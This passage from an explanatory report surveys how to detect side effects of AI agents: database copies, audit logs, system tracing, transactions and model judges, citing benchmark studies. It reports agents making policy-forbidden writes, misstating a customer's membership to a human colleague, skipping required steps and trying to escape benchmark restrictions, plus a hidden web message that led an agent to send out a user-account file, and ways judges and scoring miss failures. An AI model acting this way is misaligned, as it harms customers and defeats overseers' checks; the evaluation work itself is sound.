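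The second copy also has to be made at the right time. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, replays the correct solution to obtain the expected result, and doesn't restore the state the agent left. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again, but the researchers' software scored runs afterwards and so compared the correct solution with itself. In a demonstration, an agent that made no changes and only said goodbye passed the database check.

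A state check is reliable only if the agent can't interfere with it. *ClawsBench* (2026), which compares database states across five simulated office services, denies the agent permission to read its task files, so the agent can't look up the expected result. *ClawsBench* also reports that agents tried to escape these restrictions.

### Service logs and write records

A service's audit log can record what happened between the two copies. In the salary example, it would list the new permission, the access to the table and the removal of the permission, each with a time. It can also distinguish the actions of parallel agents if each has its own login, but not if they share a key. But a log can have gaps, as the missing Copilot entries showed, and it might record a deletion without the rows that disappeared with it.

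Even a simple record of database writes can catch violations that a model judge misses. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 conversations in τ²-bench's simulated airline and shop and recorded every database write. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and a model judge passed the run.

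Im compared the judge with a check that uses no model, only whether the task called for a write and whether one happened. Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden writes. The simple check caught all 11, while the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the version. Giving the judge the policy document or the full transcript didn't help. A stronger judge still passed 6. Given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

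The judges overlooked these writes even though they were in the transcript. When the judge assessed the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with τ²-bench's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs. Asking the same judge again would therefore have exposed few of its mistakes.

The simple check had an advantage because the benchmark specified whether each task called for a write. A company handling real requests wouldn't have that information. The check would also pass an agent that cancelled three reservations when it should have cancelled one, since it only tests whether any write happened. A company could still use the same idea to enforce clear rules, for example by flagging every cancellation of a ticket type that customers can't cancel.

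### Tracing the agent's own computer

When a coding agent runs a script whose actions its log can't record, the operating system still handles every file the script opens and every program it starts.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use this to watch agents from outside. Their tool relies on eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It records when the agent or any program it started opens a file, launches another program or connects to a network address. It also intercepts the messages between the agent and its language model at the point where the software has decrypted them. The tool then matches the two records in three ways:

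- *By ancestry*: a script's actions belong to the agent that launched it.
- *By time*: an action that closely follows a model's response probably results from it.
- *By content*: a file name or web address in the response may reappear in the action.

In a test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page, where a hidden message got it to read a file listing the computer's user accounts and send it to an outside server. *AgentSight* recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed them to a second model, which identified the attack. Comparing copies of the disk would have missed this disclosure.

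Tracing slowed three ordinary coding jobs by an average of 2.9%, so speed is little reason to avoid it. The evidence on detection is weaker because it consists of a few case studies with no count of false alarms.

Zheng and colleagues argue that tracing at this level leaves no system action unobserved. At best, that applies to the computer running the tracer. If an agent deletes a Stripe customer, the tracer can record the connection to Stripe and the reply, but not the end of the subscription, which happens on Stripe's machines. Similarly, it can record a tool uploading a private PDF only if the tool runs on the user's computer rather than the supplier's server. The trace also shows that a program opened a file, but not necessarily what the program changed. Comparing the folder with a copy from before the run would show the changes.

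### Previews and reversible transactions

Checks after a run find damage that already exists. A preview of an action's effects, as in Kubernetes' interactive deletion mode, can prevent the damage, but only if the tool can predict those effects.

A database *transaction* can go further by making the change provisionally. The program groups several changes, and other users normally don't see them until the program commits them. Until then, the program can undo the whole group, or roll it back. In the account-closing run, the tool could have opened a transaction, deleted the 40 accounts and counted the invoices. The count would have been 310 lower than before, reflecting every invoice the database deleted by cascade. Rolling back would then have restored the accounts and invoices.

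A rollback doesn't undo anything outside the database. If the webhook fires as soon as the accounts disappear, the 40 emails have already gone out when somebody cancels the deletion. If it waits until the program commits, the trial doesn't show that emails would be sent. The company could hold outgoing messages in a queue until someone approves them, but it would have to build this for each system. Long transactions can also block other programs that need the same rows.

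A preview also has to change what the agent or the user does next. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two prompt instructions on 115 tasks. Telling the agent to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% in three models, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Telling it to give a structured preview of each write lowered task completion less, but significantly reduced unauthorised writes in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus. Because both were only instructions, these results don't show how well a tool would work if it enforced the preview and showed it to a person.

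An enforced check can also fail if it has incomplete information. Im tested safeguards that examined the evidence before a write, asked the agent to correct rejected writes, or stopped the run and handed it to a person. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 11.1% of runs, and no combination of safeguards reduced that rate significantly. In the runs that Im traced, the safeguards blocked valid requests because the summary they read left out the order's status and that the customer had already proved their identity.

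### Why access to the environment was not enough in AJ-Bench

When nobody can write a fixed rule for checking a task, a developer can have a model judge inspect the environment. *AJ-Bench* tests this approach with 155 tasks and 516 runs involving web research, files and databases, and office programs. Shi and colleagues gave the judge tools to inspect the rebuilt environments for the file, database and office tasks. For web research, the judge could open pages and check the agent's claims.

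The average F1 gain was about 0.13 for both main judges, from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 0.75 without any tools, which was higher than GPT-5 mini's score with them. These models all date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher both with and without tools.

The average obscures how often the models still passed failed runs, which matters for side effects. On the file tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 wrongly passed 49.8% of failed runs without access and 49.3% with it. Its score improved because it wrongly failed fewer successful runs, 8.6% with access compared with 30.5% without. On database tasks, access reduced the share of failed runs it passed from 69.8% to 56.6%. GPT-5 mini did much better on spreadsheets, where that share fell from 36.8% to 8.8%.

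Shi and colleagues sorted the errors DeepSeek V3.2 made as a judge by cause. On the file tasks, more than 90% of the errors came after it had looked at the environment. It misread what the tool returned in 56% of the errors and drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence in 37%. About 5% came from not using a tool it needed and 2% from using the wrong one.

In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it moved only one file from each pair. The judge found all seven pairs and saw that one file from each was still in the old folder. It concluded that the instruction probably covered both files, but it passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation defensible. In another case, an agent had to fix a bug in a program but changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file but focused on the agent's edit and did not check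 the line that contained the bug.

Judges in *AJ-Bench* also had no copy of the state from before the run, so they could notice a missing file only by inferring from the transcript that it had once existed. The benchmark's labels record whether the agent completed the task, so its scores don't measure how many side effects a judge can find. A judge given a list of differences between the states before and after the run would have less to search for and less to misread, though it would still have to decide which differences the user wanted.

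### Good end states, bad procedures

Some violations leave the environment as it should be. Cao and colleagues reexamined successful τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3. A model judge read each full transcript along with the policy, looking for actions that broke the rules, false statements about the rules or the customer's data, claims about actions the agent never took, and customer wishes or questions that the agent ignored. Between 27% and 78% of each model's successes had at least one such problem. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% when these runs no longer counted as successes.

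In one run, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the customer's profile, which listed the membership as "regular". It then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member". The database hadn't changed, so the run passed. The colleague could have given the customer compensation that only Gold members get, because the note looked as if the agent had verified the membership.

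The researchers checked all 131 problem cases from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed 124. They didn't check the runs that the judge hadn't flagged, so the true share could be higher. But many of the problems are wrong statements, and not all of them would have harmed anyone. Counting only writes gives lower figures. Rabinovich and colleagues, cited by Im, found that in τ²-bench's airline tasks, 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

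*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation, such as skipping a required tool, in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench. The agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Rates this high depend on how strictly the evaluator reads the procedure.

The transcript is also the natural place to check what an agent read. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of an agent checking whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. If it searches one system and answers "no", the answer may be right, but the agent hasn't checked the other places where the report could be. In one of Flynt's case studies, two model judges gave an answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although the agent had never opened the document the answer depended on. A fixed rule applied to the list of calls gave the same answer zero. The evidence was in the transcript, but the judges needed a rule for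 reading it.

### Matching the evidence to the effect

These methods fail in different places, so the choice depends on the effect that someone wants to detect:

| Effect | Best evidence | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost or changed in the company's own database | Copies from before and after | Changes that the agent undid in between |
| Access that an agent granted and then removed | The service's audit log | Events that the service doesn't record |
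| Files changed by a script | A system trace, plus copies of the folder | Anything the script did on another computer |
| Emails sent | The mail server's log | What the recipients did |
| Costs that build up later | Later bills | Costs after the last bill |
| A private file sent to an outsider | A trace of network connections | Uploads from a supplier's server |
| Reactions in another organisation | That organisation's own records | Whatever it doesn't share |
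| Missing confirmation or a false statement | The transcript, read against the policy | Conversations outside the transcript |
| Documents the agent did or didn't read | The transcript, checked against access logs | Reading by other programs |

For a company that has only transcripts, copying its own database is usually the best addition. The copies reveal cascading changes that don't appear in any return text, and nobody has to guess in advance which table an agent might damage. The copy from before the run can also help restore lost data. Audit logs are the next best addition because they record temporary changes and which login made them.

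Evaluators still need the transcript to judge whether a change was permitted. A deleted account looks the same in the database whether the customer asked for the deletion, refused it or was never consulted. An evaluator therefore has to check each change against the request and the conversation, which is easier when starting from a list of five changes than from a transcript of several hundred calls.

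Emails, payments to outsiders and disclosures need a check beforehand, because even a perfect record can't undo them. Asking for confirmation every time would reduce task completion too much, judging by the drop of 13 to 17 points. A company can limit this loss by requiring approval only for actions it can't reverse. The agent can make other changes freely, as long as the company keeps a copy of the old state to restore.
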